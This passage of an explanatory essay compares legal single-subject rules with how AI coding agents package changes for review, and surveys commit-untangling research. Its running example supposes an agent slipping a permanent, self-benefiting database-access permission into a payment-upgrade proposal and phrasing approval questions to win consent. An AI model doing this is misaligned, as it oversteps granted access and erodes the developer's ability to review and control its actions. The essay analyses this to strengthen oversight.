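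The strict approach has not produced predictable results either. Hasen and Matsusaka describe two opinions that the Florida court issued on the same day in March 2006. The court struck down an initiative to move redistricting to a commission and require single-member districts, but upheld one to limit marriage to a man and a woman and prevent civil unions with the rights of marriage. A Georgia court struck down a measure much like the marriage initiative because it considered marriage and civil unions separate subjects, though the state's supreme court later reversed that decision.

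### Voters' actual preferences

*A Theory of Direct Democracy and the Single Subject Rule* (Cooter and Gilbert, 2010) proposes a test based on voters' preferences instead of judgments about subject matter. An initiative's sponsors could combine provisions only if a voter's support for one depends on whether the others pass, and would have to separate the rest.

Suppose the longer retry timeout is worth −1 to the developer with the old library, which responds quickly, and +2 with the slower new one. She can't decide on the timeout until she knows whether the library will be upgraded, so her preferences are inseparable and the agent may bundle the two changes. If the timeout were instead worth −1 with the old library and −3 with the new one, she would refuse it either way, even though its value still varies, so the agent would have to propose it separately.

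To apply the test to an initiative, a court would need evidence of what voters think, mainly from polls. If most voters saw the provisions as contingent on one another, the package would go on the ballot. Hasen and Matsusaka doubt this would work, because poll results change with the wording of the questions and campaigns would try to influence them. They imagine an advertisement telling voters that same-sex marriage and civil unions are the "same issue". On technical matters such as redistricting, many people have no settled view. Judges facing contradictory polls would have to rely on their own intuitions, and Hasen and Matsusaka cite their own evidence that a judge's politics then affects the result.

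They also describe a case in which accurate polling still leads to an odd outcome. A large majority supports a combined measure on marriage and civil unions and wants to vote on it in that form. But 51 percent tell pollsters that the two issues aren't linked, so a court removes the measure from the ballot.

Cooter and Gilbert replied that their critics seemed to confuse opposing the single-subject rule with opposing the test. This is a fair response to the argument that some logrolls do good, because any effective ban on logrolling would stop some good ones. The objection about polls is different because it concerns whether anyone could apply the test reliably.

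Inseparable preferences may only mean that someone has to make her decisions in a certain order. Once the developer has accepted the upgrade, she knows enough to decide on the timeout, so the agent takes a choice away from her if it combines the two. Combining is easier to justify for voters, who answer all their ballot questions on the same day and can't wait for one result before deciding on the next. It is also justified for an atomic unit, such as the version bump and the call edits.

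For legislatures, Gilbert proposes a different test for identifying riders. A court would first divide a bill into components, each made up of provisions that need one another to be effective. A tax and the spending it pays for could be one component. The court would then ask whether each component would win a majority if legislators voted on it separately and kept all their promises to one another.

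He gives an example with 100 legislators. Forty support measure A, another 40 support measure B, and the two groups agree to pass both. A committee of nine, drawn from both groups, then attaches measure C, which only those nine support. The bill passes with 55 votes because enough of the others still prefer all three measures to none. In separate votes, A and B would each get 80 votes, because the two groups would honor their agreement. C would get nine, so it is a rider, and the bill violates the rule.

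In a second version, the committee has nine members, all legislators from outside both groups. They dislike A and B, and will release them for a vote only if the other 80 promise to support C. If everyone keeps those promises, C gets 89 votes in a separate vote and counts as part of a logroll. C is just as unpopular on its merits as before, but the test result differs because of how C got into the bill.

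Judges rarely know what legislators promised one another, but Gilbert thinks they can find useful evidence. A provision added by a vote of the full chamber had majority support, so it can't be a rider. A provision that came from a committee is more suspect, especially if the rules prevented amendments or several members tried to remove it. Gilbert accepts that judges would still have to guess in some cases. But Briffault argues in *The Single-Subject Rule* that it will often be hard to tell whether a law resulted from logrolling or whether a provision is a rider, and that stricter enforcement could undo compromises that important laws depend on.

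Gilbert's test reduces to whether the reviewer would approve each component by itself when there is only one reviewer, who has no votes to trade. How closely the components are related then matters only for deciding which of them need one another. Gilbert accepts combining several popular measures to save time, so an agent could attach an unrelated change that the reviewer would welcome. But he also requires the bill's title to give notice of its contents, so a proposal titled "Upgrade payment library" that widened database access would fail on that ground too.

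### Shareholder votes

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, requires a company to list each separate matter on the form that shareholders use to vote, even if the matters are related. The company therefore can't defend a package just by showing that its parts are connected, as a sponsor can under most single-subject rules.

The best-known case is *Greenlight Capital v. Apple* (2013). Greenlight, an investment fund that owned Apple shares, wanted the company to issue preferred stock, a type of share whose holders receive dividends before ordinary shareholders do. Apple asked its shareholders to approve several amendments to its charter in one vote. Greenlight supported an amendment that helped introduce majority voting for directors, but opposed another that removed the board's power to issue preferred stock without shareholders' approval.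 A federal judge in New York blocked the vote after finding that Apple had probably broken the rule by combining separate matters, even though the amendments all changed the same document.

The following year, the SEC's staff issued guidance that a company can still combine changes if they are "inextricably intertwined", as when holders of preferred stock accept a lower dividend in exchange for a later maturity date. Each term depends on the other, so separate votes would make little sense. This resembles Gilbert's distinction between an exchange and a rider. The staff also doesn't usually object if a company attaches immaterial changes to an important one. For an agent's proposals, that exception would cover most reformatting, so the developer wouldn't have to decide on every change of line spacing.

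### Stricter review of private benefits

Marshfield proposes that courts sort initiatives by type before deciding how strictly to review them. Courts would let an initiative on general policy go to the voters if a reasonable person could identify a subject that unites its provisions, other than the fact that the sponsors had combined them.

If an initiative contained a private or local benefit, the court would look more closely and ask whether a reasonable person who received the benefit could still reject another part of the initiative, which would suggest a logroll. It would also ask whether a reasonable person who didn't receive the benefit could want the rest without it, which would suggest a rider. Marshfield's example is an initiative that legalizes marijuana but lets only four counties license and tax its sale. Voters in those counties might oppose legalization but accept it for the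 revenue, while voters elsewhere might well support legalization but object to the privilege.

This leaves judges with less to guess, because they compare the rest of the measure with one identifiable benefit instead of imagining every possible way to divide it. State courts also have experience recognizing such benefits, since many state constitutions restrict laws that favor particular people or places. Marshfield would treat private burdens the same way, such as the charge on the sugar industry in the Everglades case. His proposal would therefore keep close review for that initiative and drop it for the one on health care providers. He concedes that courts might apply even this version badly, in which case he says they should let voters decide on these initiatives too.

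The proposal does little about an unwanted change that benefits nobody in particular. An unpopular general policy could still pass because it was bundled with a popular one, and Marshfield accepts this.

### The payment upgrade under each test

The table shows whether each legal test would let the new tests (T), the retry timeout (R), the reformatting (F) and the permission (P) stay in the same proposal as the version bump (V) and the call edits (C). Several answers are matters of judgment, and a court might decide them differently.

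| Test | V with C | T | R | F | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common purpose, broadly described | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| House rule, applied to her request | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Massachusetts reasonable voter | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| Florida oneness of purpose | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Separable preferences | Yes | Yes | Only if her answer depends on the upgrade | No | No |
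| Gilbert's separate vote | Yes | Yes | Only if she would approve it alone | Yes | No |
| SEC rule | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Marshfield's proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All the legal tests keep V and C together, since nobody has a reason to accept one and refuse the other. Almost all of them also allow the new tests to be bundled with the upgrade. Florida's does not, because someone could want the upgrade and object to those particular new tests.

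The tests disagree more about the timeout than about any other part. It passes when relatedness is enough, because it concerns payments and the shop's own code. Stricter tests separate it because it changes how the shop treats customers whose payments fail, which is a decision in its own right. The two tests based on preferences can't be applied until someone finds out what the developer thinks, and even then their results can differ. If she would refuse the timeout with the old library but wants it with the new one, her preferences are inseparable and the timeout can stay under Cooter and Gilbert's test. Under Gilbert's test, it would fail if she voted on it separately assuming the old library, and pass if she voted assuming the new one. The second assumption makes more sense, since the agent is proposing the timeout for use with the new library.

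Nearly every test removes the permission from the bundle, but for different reasons. It fails the separable-preferences test because the developer can decide on it without knowing about the upgrade, even if she would happily grant it. It fails Gilbert's test because she would refuse it, so it could stay if she changed her mind. Under Marshfield's proposal, it is singled out because it benefits the agent. Only the broad version of the common-purpose test might allow it, and only if the agent described the purpose as something like "maintaining payments and the access this requires".

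A real dependency would complicate the answer. Suppose the new library stores payment records in a different format, and the agent needs database access to convert them. Access to those records during the conversion would then belong with V and C, but permanent access to the whole database would not. The developer should split the permission, even though it looks like one part. The fact that any provision can be split causes a lot of trouble in court, but here it helps the reviewer.

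Judges have to guess at preferences, but an agent can ask the developer whether she would accept the permission by itself and whether her answer about the timeout depends on the upgrade. With three team leads, it can ask all three instead of generalizing from a sample. The developer can also answer some questions in advance, for example by instructing the agent to propose every access change separately.

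Hasen and Matsusaka's worry about the wording of polls still applies, because the agent may write the approval question. "Include the access needed for this upgrade?" will probably get more approvals than "Give this agent permanent access to all customer records?", even if both describe the same change. The Massachusetts court's practice of reading unclear provisions against their drafters would help. If the agent describes an item only as "configure database access", the developer can treat it as a separate matter until the agent specifies which records it would open and for how long.

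## How judges have applied the single-subject rule in practice

When a legal test is as loose as "oneness of purpose", a judge who dislikes an initiative can usually find a second subject in it. Matsusaka and Hasen looked for evidence that judges do this. *Aggressive Enforcement of the Single Subject Rule* (2010), which they summarize in *Judges’ Political Preferences Seem to Explain Voting in Single Subject Cases*, examines 765 votes that appellate judges cast in 154 cases between 1997 and 2006. The cases came from California, Colorado, Florida, Oregon and Washington, which all use initiatives heavily.

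### Judges' parties and their votes

Matsusaka and Hasen classified 70 percent of the judges as Democrats and 30 percent as Republicans. When they had no direct evidence of a judge's party, they used the nominating governor's. They classified 57 percent of the initiatives as conservative, such as one denying government benefits to illegal immigrants, and 24 percent as liberal, such as environmental regulations. The other 19 percent, including gambling measures, had no obvious leaning. A judge "agreed" with an initiative if a Democrat was voting on a liberal one or a Republican on a conservative one, and otherwise "disagreed". These labels are guesses based on party, since nobody asked the judges what they thought of each policy.

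They also divided the states by how strictly the courts enforce the rule, counting California and Washington as restrained and Colorado, Florida and Oregon as aggressive. California's record fits its label. The state has had the rule since 1948, but its supreme court went decades without finding that an initiative broke it, as Uelmen notes in *Review of Initiatives by the California Supreme Court, 2000–2010* (2011).

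The table shows how often judges voted to uphold an initiative.

| | Judge expected to agree | Judge expected to disagree | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained states | 88.3% | 80.6% | 7.7 points |
| Aggressive states | 83.2% | 41.1% | 42.1 points |

Initiatives that judges were expected to like did only 5 percentage points worse in the aggressive states than in the restrained ones, while the others did almost 40 points worse. Nearly all the extra strictness fell on initiatives that the judge probably opposed, whereas a strict test applied neutrally should reduce both rates by similar amounts.

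Matsusaka and Hasen then used regressions to control for other possible influences, including the initiative's length in words, the level of the court and the years until the judge next faced election. Agreement still strongly predicted votes in the aggressive states but not in the restrained ones. Matsusaka and Hasen say the size of the effect seems unprecedented in research on judicial voting.

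Another possible explanation is that sponsors of conservative initiatives drafted them more broadly. Most of the judges were Democrats, so most "disagree" votes would have been on conservative initiatives. A rough calculation suggests that this can't explain the whole gap. If the aggressive states had the same mix of judges and initiatives as the full sample, about 85 percent of "disagree" votes and half of "agree" votes would have concerned conservative initiatives. Even if every judge had rejected every conservative initiative and upheld every liberal one, the gap would have been only about 34 points. (Read literally, the definition also counts every vote on a gambling measure as disagreement, which could raise that limit to about 39.)

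The study has other weaknesses. Each case had about five votes, and judges who sit together influence one another, so the 765 votes are weaker evidence than 765 independent decisions would be. Couch's *Judging the Bench* describes an earlier study of a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., in which the party of a judge's colleagues predicted the judge's vote better than the judge's own party did. With only two restrained states and three aggressive ones, some other difference between the states may also have contributed to the result.

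The party measure is crude, as Matsusaka and Hasen acknowledge. Random mistakes in classifying judges or initiatives would usually make the measured gap smaller than the true one. A more serious problem is that a judge's party can predict a vote without being the reason for it. In Couch's article, Gilbert gives the example of Justice Antonin Scalia, whose votes might have reflected either his conservative politics or his close reading of legal texts. This problem matters less here than in most such studies, because a judge with a consistent method should apply it to liberal and conservative initiatives alike.

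In *What's Next for the Single Subject Rule?*, Matsusaka and Hasen argue that partisan results emerge when judges have no neutral principles to guide them. They don't accuse the judges of deliberate bias. Barbara Spellman, who teaches law and psychology, suggests in Couch's article that this could happen innocently, because judges may know some earlier cases better than others and see a new case as similar to the ones they know.

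### Counting subjects with a survey

In *Does Law Matter?* (2011), Gilbert tried to measure the law separately from the judges' politics. He surveyed law students who didn't know how the courts had ruled (Seal, *New Professor Unites Study of Public Law, Economics*). He asked them whether each ballot proposition involved more than one subject and compared their answers with the judges' decisions.

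The students' answers strongly predicted the judges' votes. A judge was 78 percentage points more likely to find a violation in the proposition with the highest subject count than in the one with the lowest. Ideology also predicted votes, especially when a proposition was politically prominent or the law was unclear. Gilbert told Seal that politics matters but law matters more, at least in the cases he examined.

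Both studies can be right. The invented figures below show the chance that a judge finds a violation under a strict test.

| Students' view of the initiative | Judge who likes the policy | Judge who dislikes it |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all see one subject | 5% | 10% |
| They are evenly split | 20% | 70% |
| Nearly all see several subjects | 80% | 90% |

The chance of a violation rises by 75 points for one judge and 80 for the other from the top row to the bottom row, much as Gilbert found. The judges' politics changes that chance by 50 points in the middle row but only 5 or 10 in the others. If eight cases in ten belong in the middle row and one in each of the others, the average difference is 41.5 points, close to what Matsusaka and Hasen found. It is plausible that so many cases are unclear, because people seldom go to court when they agree about what the law requires. A lenient court would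 uphold most initiatives in the middle row whatever its judges thought of them, which would explain the small gap in California and Washington.

The 78-point and 42-point figures can't show whether law or politics matters more, because Gilbert compared the two extremes of his sample, while Matsusaka and Hasen averaged over all their cases. Marshfield, who cites both studies, calls a judge's policy preferences the best indicator of how courts apply the rule strictly. That may be true of unclear cases, but Gilbert's result suggests that a large difference in the number of subjects matters a great deal.

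Gilbert's measure also has a weakness, because the students could see what each proposition would do, even though they didn't know the rulings. A student who opposed a ban on same-sex marriage and civil unions might have been more inclined to see two subjects in it. If students and judges had similar politics, some of what Gilbert counted as law would be shared political opinion. The wording of the questions could also have affected the answers, as Hasen and Matsusaka warned about polls of voters.

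### Strictness and vagueness

Matsusaka and Hasen conclude that courts should either enforce the rule leniently or do without it. Ivan (2011), in *Revising Judicial Application of the Single Subject Rule to Initiative Petitions*, instead blames inconsistent enforcement. Ivan argues that if courts applied a strict rule the same way every time, sponsors could write initiatives to fit it, and voters who found it too narrow could change it.

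Ivan reviewed all 88 single-subject challenges to initiatives that reached Colorado's supreme court from 1994, when the state extended its rule to initiatives, to the end of 2009. The court found a violation in 56 percent of them. A board of state officials had already examined the petitions, so sponsors' ignorance of the law is unlikely to explain so many failures. Ivan concludes that the outcome seemed to depend more on an initiative's policy than on a consistent legal test.

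Three decisions the court issued on the same day in 1995 show how hard its reasoning was to follow. It approved an initiative that let employees sue over unsafe workplaces and subtracted their workers' compensation benefits from any award. It rejected one that required the state to protect streams for public use and had voters elect the directors of local water districts. The sponsors could expect elected directors to be more sympathetic to public use, but the court said the two changes weren't "necessarily connected". It also rejected a set of changes to the procedures for initiatives, referendums and recall elections, although Ivan thinks the same people would have supported all of them. Ivan suggests these results would make sense if the court separated any provisions that could stand alone, but the court never stated such a rule.

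This is useful evidence that the court's tests were unclear. The evidence of political bias is weaker, because it rests on Ivan's reading of the opinions rather than a measure of the judges' views. The 56 percent figure adds little, since opponents choose which initiatives to challenge.

Opponents in Colorado could also benefit from a challenge they lost. Sponsors had to stop collecting signatures until the court ruled, and the delay used up much of the time they had to qualify for the ballot. Ivan infers that few challenged initiatives reached the ballot that year.

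Matsusaka and Hasen's figures can't show whether strict enforcement or a vague test lets ideology influence judges, because the states that enforced the rule aggressively had both. Cooter and Gilbert accept that both empirical studies show this influence, but argue that it could affect fewer cases if the test were clearer. They also expect fewer lawsuits, because sponsors would know how to comply. Matsusaka and Hasen doubt that anyone can write such a test, since judges and scholars have been trying for decades.

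Even a clear rule may constrain judges less than its drafters hope. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a realistic case about a car accident. They randomly varied the law, whether it was a precise rule or a broader standard, and which side was more sympathetic. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions or that rules constrained judges more than standards, and no evidence that sympathy had an effect.

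This is a reason not to rely on clear wording alone, but the experiment was small and could have missed moderate effects. A car accident case is also less likely to divide judges by party than many single-subject cases. The Brennan Center's *How Much Is Too Much in a Bill or Amendment?* describes recent single-subject cases about abortion, immigration and minimum wages, the kinds of prominent issues on which Gilbert found that ideology mattered most.

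### Effects on laws and voters

There is much less evidence about whether single-subject rules achieve anything. Matsusaka and Hasen wrote that they knew of no empirical study showing that initiatives with several subjects had harmed the public. Without evidence of harm, it is hard to show that preventing such initiatives does any good, but the lack of studies doesn't mean that bundling is harmless.

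Another likely drawback of aggressive enforcement is that sponsors may decide not to spend money on an initiative if its survival in court depends on which judges hear the case. Voters would then have fewer proposals to choose from, and Matsusaka and Hasen cite research suggesting that policy would follow majority opinion less closely as a result.

*Critics of the Legislature’s productivity ignore a key legal distinction*, an opinion article in CommonWealth Beacon, roughly compares state legislatures with and without a single-subject rule for bills, using a ranking of states by how much legislation they enacted in 2021. The top 30 included 28 of the 43 states with a rule (65 percent) but only two of the seven without one, Rhode Island and Maine (29 percent). The article attributes the difference to legislatures needing more bills if each can cover only one subject.

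That explanation is reasonable, but six of the seven states without a rule are in New England, so the difference could reflect something else about the region's legislatures. The number of bills also doesn't show whether legislators read them more carefully, rejected more unwanted provisions or spent less, since they could divide one large bill into ten and pass all ten unchanged.

Comparing states by whether they have a rule also ignores how differently they enforce it. In CSG Midwest's *In the Midwest, every state constitution has a single-subject rule* (2024), the political scientist David Schultz says that Minnesota's rule has been "de facto dead" for 25 years. North Dakota's supreme court used the rule in 2023 to strike down a bill that dealt mostly with government operations and spending. A better study would follow the same state before and after its courts became stricter, and track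 what happened to individual provisions as well as the number of bills.

The evidence on voters is also indirect. The research that Marshfield cites, including the survey on car-insurance initiatives, doesn't show whether voters would understand separate questions better. It may not apply to an initiative that nobody campaigns against, since voters would then have few cues.

### Checking how agents package their work

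The developer reviewing the payment upgrade can refuse any part because she dislikes it. If her opinion of a change affects whether she thinks it belongs in the bundle, the decision is still hers. The problem in the court cases arises when someone who is supposed to check only how a proposal is packaged also cares whether it succeeds.

Suppose the shop lets a security engineer send back any proposal that isn't "about one thing", and he would rather replace the payment library than upgrade it. He could send back an upgrade proposal containing the version bump, the edited calls and the tests because code and tests are two things, then accept an equally broad proposal for the library he prefers. He might sincerely believe he was applying the same standard to both. An agent that checks its own bundles could make the opposite mistake and decide that wider database access is part of the upgrade.

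Studies of judges can't show how often engineers or language models would do this. But a company could check its own records for the problem by comparing how often the engineer returns proposals he supports with how often he returns those he opposes. It could also use Gilbert's method and ask colleagues who don't know the engineer's decisions whether each proposal has more than one purpose.

The narrower instruction to propose every access change separately would leave the engineer less room for interpretation than "about one thing", but it would not address the longer retry timeout.

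## Finding the smallest parts that work on their own

Deciding whether two parts share a subject takes judgment, but a developer can often test whether one part works without the other. In the payment upgrade, she could apply the version bump to a copy of the shop's code, leave out the call edits, and see the checkout fail. Database designers and programmers both call changes that belong together "atomic", but they mean different properties.

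In databases, an atomic change happens completely or not at all. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) compares it to a contract, which binds either all the parties or none. Programmers usually call a commit (a recorded set of code changes) atomic when it serves a single purpose. *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (Hou, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses this second meaning. In one of its examples, three edits to a software test change the name of the data index that the test creates, searches and then deletes. The edits serve one purpose, but analysis tools find no dependency between them because the name appears as separate text in each place.

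Hou and colleagues sampled 734 commits from two projects. Related changes with no explicit dependency in the code appeared in 71 percent of the sampled commits from one project and 62 percent from the other. A tool that groups edits by purpose will therefore often disagree with one that groups them by dependency. But these percentages probably overstate how often a reviewer could split a commit safely, because the tools miss some real dependencies. For example, if a commit renames an index in a test, and the reviewer accepts the new name where the test creates the index but not where it deletes it, the test will try to delete an index that doesn't exist.

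Linked edits can also sometimes be separated. *ATOMIZER* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a real commit with two edits that involve the same variable. One changes the variable's declaration to stop a compiler warning, and the other corrects a mistyped function name. The edits solve unrelated problems, so a reviewer could reasonably want either without the other.

### The dependency graph

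A *dependency graph* records which parts need which others. Each part is a point, and an arrow runs from X to Y if X works only when the reviewer also approves Y. In the payment upgrade, the version bump (V) and the call edits (C) point to each other, and the new tests (T) point to both. The retry timeout (R), the reformatting (F) and the permission (P) have no arrows.

A set of approved parts works if no arrow leads out of it. V, C and R work as a set, but V and T don't, because both need C. Two parts belong to the same atomic unit if arrows lead from each to the other, directly or through other parts. V and C need each other, so they form one unit. T is a separate unit because no arrow leads back to it. The six parts make five units (VC, T, R, F and P), and the only remaining arrow leads from T to VC.

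Only 24 of the 64 possible outcomes work, because V, C and T allow three working combinations and R, F and P allow eight. How many the developer can reach depends on how the agent packages the parts.

| Packages | Decisions | Possible outcomes | Working outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six parts together | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| V, C and T; R and F; P | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| V and C; T; R; F; P | 5 | 32 | 24 |
| Each part separately | 6 | 64 | 24 |

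Separating V from C adds one decision and 32 possible outcomes, all of them broken. Splitting a proposal into parts smaller than its atomic units adds no useful choices for the reviewer.

How much choice she has depends on the arrows between units as well as the number of units. Five independent units allow 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 outcomes. If each unit needed the one before it, there would be only six, because she could only choose how many to accept, from zero to five. An agent that builds every change on top of the previous one leaves her with little choice, even if it submits each change separately.

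The arrows also depend on what counts as working. The shop's code runs without the new tests, but the shop might have a rule against changing payment code without adding tests. V and C would then need T, so all three would form one unit, leaving 2 × 8 = 16 outcomes. Arrows can't show that a part needs either of two others, or that two parts conflict, such as one edit that sets a timeout to 30 seconds and another that sets it to 60. An agent may also report a dependency that doesn't exist.

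### Dividing a code change automatically

An agent may return hundreds of changed lines without marking where one part ends and the next begins. *Commit untangling* divides such a change into smaller commits. A tool splits the change into *hunks*, which are contiguous blocks of added and deleted lines, then groups the hunks and puts the groups in order. Researchers developed these methods for human programmers, who also mix unrelated changes in one commit. Studies cited by Zhu and colleagues found such mixing in 11 to 40 percent of commits.

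Many older tools grouped edits by dependencies or position in the code. Atomizer, a system by Zhu and colleagues, uses a language model to infer each edit's purpose. The model describes what changed, how the change affects the program and why the developer probably made it, then assigns a category such as "bug fix" and writes a one-line summary. A grouping agent combines edits with similar summaries. A reviewing agent then identifies the main purpose of each group and sends back any edit that doesn't fit, for up to three rounds. In the example of the shared variable, the grouping agent might combine the two edits because both are fixes, and the reviewing agent would then separate them.

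Zhu and colleagues tested Atomizer on artificial C# commits, each made by combining two or three real ones, so they knew the original grouping. Atomizer put 57 percent of the changed statements in the right group, compared with 50.5 percent for the best earlier tool and 51 percent for Atomizer without its reviewing agent. Replacing GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3 changed the average by less than a point. On a small set of real commits that experts had labeled, Atomizer scored 62 percent for C# and 65 percent for Java. These tests didn't check whether the separated commits would run.

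### Keeping every version runnable

*Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents RucTangle, a system that divides an agent's patch into commits so that the code still runs after each one.

Three edits illustrate the problem. Edit A changes the logging level, which controls how much the program records about its own activity. Edit B replaces "local" with "sqlite" in the program's list of available backends, and edit C changes the default backend from "local" to "sqlite". When the program loads, it looks up the default in the list. B alone removes the current default from the list, and C alone sets the default to a backend that isn't in the list yet. The program fails to load in both cases, so B and C can't be separate commits in either order. They form an atomic unit, while A can have its own commit.

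RucTangle first splits the patch into small edits. A language-model agent groups them by purpose, proposes an order and writes a message for each commit. If one edit serves several purposes, as when a new file contains several features, the agent can split it further. RucTangle then confirms that every edit appears in exactly one commit, applies the commits one at a time and checks the code after each.

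If a check fails, RucTangle tries reordering the commits, since one may have failed only because it needs a file that a later one adds. If that doesn't help, the agent receives the error and has up to two more sessions to regroup the edits. As a last resort, RucTangle merges the failing commit with the next one and keeps merging until the code runs. The final code is always the same as in the original patch.

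Jiang and colleagues compared RucTangle with four other methods on 131 patches from an agent that used Claude Opus 4.6. The patches came from 100 Python projects, and the median patch had 21 hunks. A patch of that size has about two million possible subsets of hunks, too many for any tool to test.

| Method | Average commits per patch | Histories with a version that won't run | Tests that break temporarily |
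|---|---|---|---|
| One commit per file | 11.2 | 27.5% | 20.9% |
| One commit per hunk | 29.7 | 37.4% | 32.4% |
| Armchr, an existing tool | 6.5 | 20.6% | 16.4% |
| Atomizer, adapted to Python | 7.5 | 26.2% | 20.7% |
| RucTangle | 8.6 | 0% | 1.7% |

RucTangle's 0 percent is partly due to its design. It assumes that the completed patch runs, so it can always merge commits until nothing fails. A tool that left every patch whole would also get 0 percent. The other results are more informative. RucTangle produced a median of eight commits per patch and left fewer than 1 percent of patches undivided. It also broke far fewer tests along the way, although it didn't use test results to choose the groups.

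The check is fairly weak because code counts as runnable if pytest, a Python testing tool, can find and load the tests, even if they then fail. Suppose the shop's website were written in Python. If its code imported a renamed payment function by name, separating V from C would cause a loading error and fail the check. But if the code imported the whole library and called the function only when a customer paid, the tests would load normally and the error would appear only when one of them ran. To find such dependencies, a team would also have to run the tests after each commit.

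A runnable history also gives a reviewer fewer choices than the number of commits suggests. RucTangle checks the code after the first commit, after the first two, and so on, so eight commits give nine tested stopping points, including the start. If all eight were independent, there would be 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 working outcomes. The checks don't establish whether the reviewer could reject the third commit and keep the fourth, so the order of the commits matters. In the payment upgrade, the developer could accept everything except the permission if the agent put it last, but if the agent put it first, every tested version after the start would include it.

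Jiang and colleagues also found that the smaller commits helped some agents repair faulty patches. The researchers gave two repair agents 453 patches that had broken working tests. With RucTangle's commit histories, the success rate rose from 26.9 to 31.3 percent for Qwen3-Coder-Next and from 30.8 to 36 percent for Nemotron. In a smaller test of four other models, two improved, one stayed the same and one did slightly worse. RucTangle also told the agents which commit had probably caused the fault, so the smaller commits alone may not explain the gains. The study didn't test human reviewers.

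The generated commit messages sometimes did harm. One patch mistakenly deleted line breaks that a program needed, and its message described them as "redundant". A repair agent found the deletion but kept reconsidering its correct fix because of the message, and ran out of steps without changing anything. A reviewer who relied on the message could make the same mistake.

### Comparing agents' groupings with developers'

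In *AtomicCommitBench*, Lin, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether agents divide a change the way its developer did. They collected 800 episodes from ten Python projects. Each episode was a run of two to eight consecutive commits by one author, with no more than 48 hours between commits. They merged each run into a single patch, hid the project's history and had agents divide the patch back into commits.

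The commits almost always applied in order without conflicts. On a scale where 1 means that every step applied, all the methods except random grouping scored above 0.988. Applying without conflicts is a weaker requirement than RucTangle's, because an edit can apply cleanly as text and still leave code that won't load. Edits B and C in the backend example would meet the weaker requirement in either order.

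To measure agreement with the developer, Lin and colleagues used the adjusted Rand index, which compares pairs of hunks. Suppose there are N pairs in total. The developer puts a of them in the same group, the agent puts b of them in the same group, and s pairs are together in both groupings. Random groups of the same sizes would share about ab/N pairs. The score is

(s − ab/N) / ((a + b)/2 − ab/N)

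so that 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Treating each part of the payment upgrade as one hunk gives 15 pairs. If the developer would group V, C and T and keep the rest separate, a is 3. An agent that also put the permission, P, in that group would have b = 6 and s = 3, for a score of (3 − 1.2) / (4.5 − 1.2), or about 0.55. An agent that left P out but separated the tests from V and C would score only 0.44, even though the developer could then decide on the tests separately and no unrelated change would be bundled in. Adding the reformatting instead of the permission would also score 0.55, because the index measures how closely the agent's grouping matches one developer's and doesn't account for how dangerous an added part is.

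On the 800 episodes, the agents and the simple rules that Lin and colleagues compared them with scored between 0.03 and 0.46. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.46 in Codex. In Claude Code, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 scored 0.43, MiniMax-M2.5 scored 0.31 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 0.29. Making one commit per file, regardless of what the code does, scored 0.34, which beat two of the four agents. On the hardest episodes, GPT-5.4 scored 0.41, but Kimi K2.5 fell to 0.12.

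The agents often kept unrelated edits together because they were in the same file, or attached a test to the nearest edit instead of the one it supported. Lin and colleagues then gave the agents hints about dependencies and the role of each hunk. This raised MiniMax's score by 0.08 and Kimi's by 0.05 but made almost no difference to the two stronger agents.

Some agents also left hunks out or assigned them twice. GPT-5.4 returned a complete assignment in 798 of the 800 episodes, but Kimi did so in 550. Lin and colleagues corrected these errors before scoring. In real use, a hunk left out of every group could reach the final code without anyone accepting or rejecting it, unless the software checked for omissions as RucTangle does.

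A low score doesn't necessarily mean a bad division, since one developer might keep a small cleanup with the bug fix that prompted it while another would separate them. GPT-5.4's and GLM-5's divisions matched each other more closely, at 0.59, than either model's matched the developers'.

Lin and colleagues therefore added a measure that doesn't treat the developer's grouping as the correct answer. They removed each commit in turn from the finished code, reran the tests that the episode had changed, and counted the share of failures that appeared in only one removal. The developers' commits and GPT-5.4's both scored 0.92, and Kimi's scored 0.78. This measure is closer to what a reviewer needs, since removing one commit is like rejecting one part. But only 151 episodes had suitable tests, and a single large commit can score well without dividing anything.

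The benchmark also gives reason to be cautious about Atomizer's results on artificial commits. A simple untangling method scored 0.33 higher on patches that Lin and colleagues assembled from unrelated episodes than on real patches. Commits from one working session often touch the same files and share helper code, so the boundaries between them are harder to find.

OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models, and current agents may well agree with developers more often. RucTangle's newer results, from October 2026, don't include an agreement score, so they can't show whether this is true.

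### Payments, messages and other actions outside the code

Even if the developer approves V and C together, the agent could install the new library and crash before it edits the calls. With code, the agent can avoid this by preparing both edits in a copy and then replacing the live version in one step. Databases offer a similar guarantee through *transactions*, which are groups of actions that either all take effect or leave no effects behind. Gray explains that a database can do this by logging each old value before changing it, then restoring the old values if a later step fails.

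Some actions have no old value to restore. Gray calls an action, such as dispensing cash, "real" if nobody can undo it. A transaction has to hold back its real actions until everything else has succeeded.

Gray also considers a travel agent who books flights, cars and hotel rooms with different companies. Each company treats its booking as complete, so the travel agent can't erase it if the customer cancels the trip. She has to run a *compensating transaction*, such as canceling the reservation. Gray proposes that the system record the compensating step when it makes each booking. If no automatic step works, the system can send a person a request for help.

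*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) developed this idea for databases. A *saga* is a long transaction divided into shorter ones. The system guarantees that either all of them finish or it runs compensating transactions for those that finished. This is weaker than atomicity because other people can see and act on the intermediate steps. For example, a hotel might turn away a guest because of a booking that is later cancelled.

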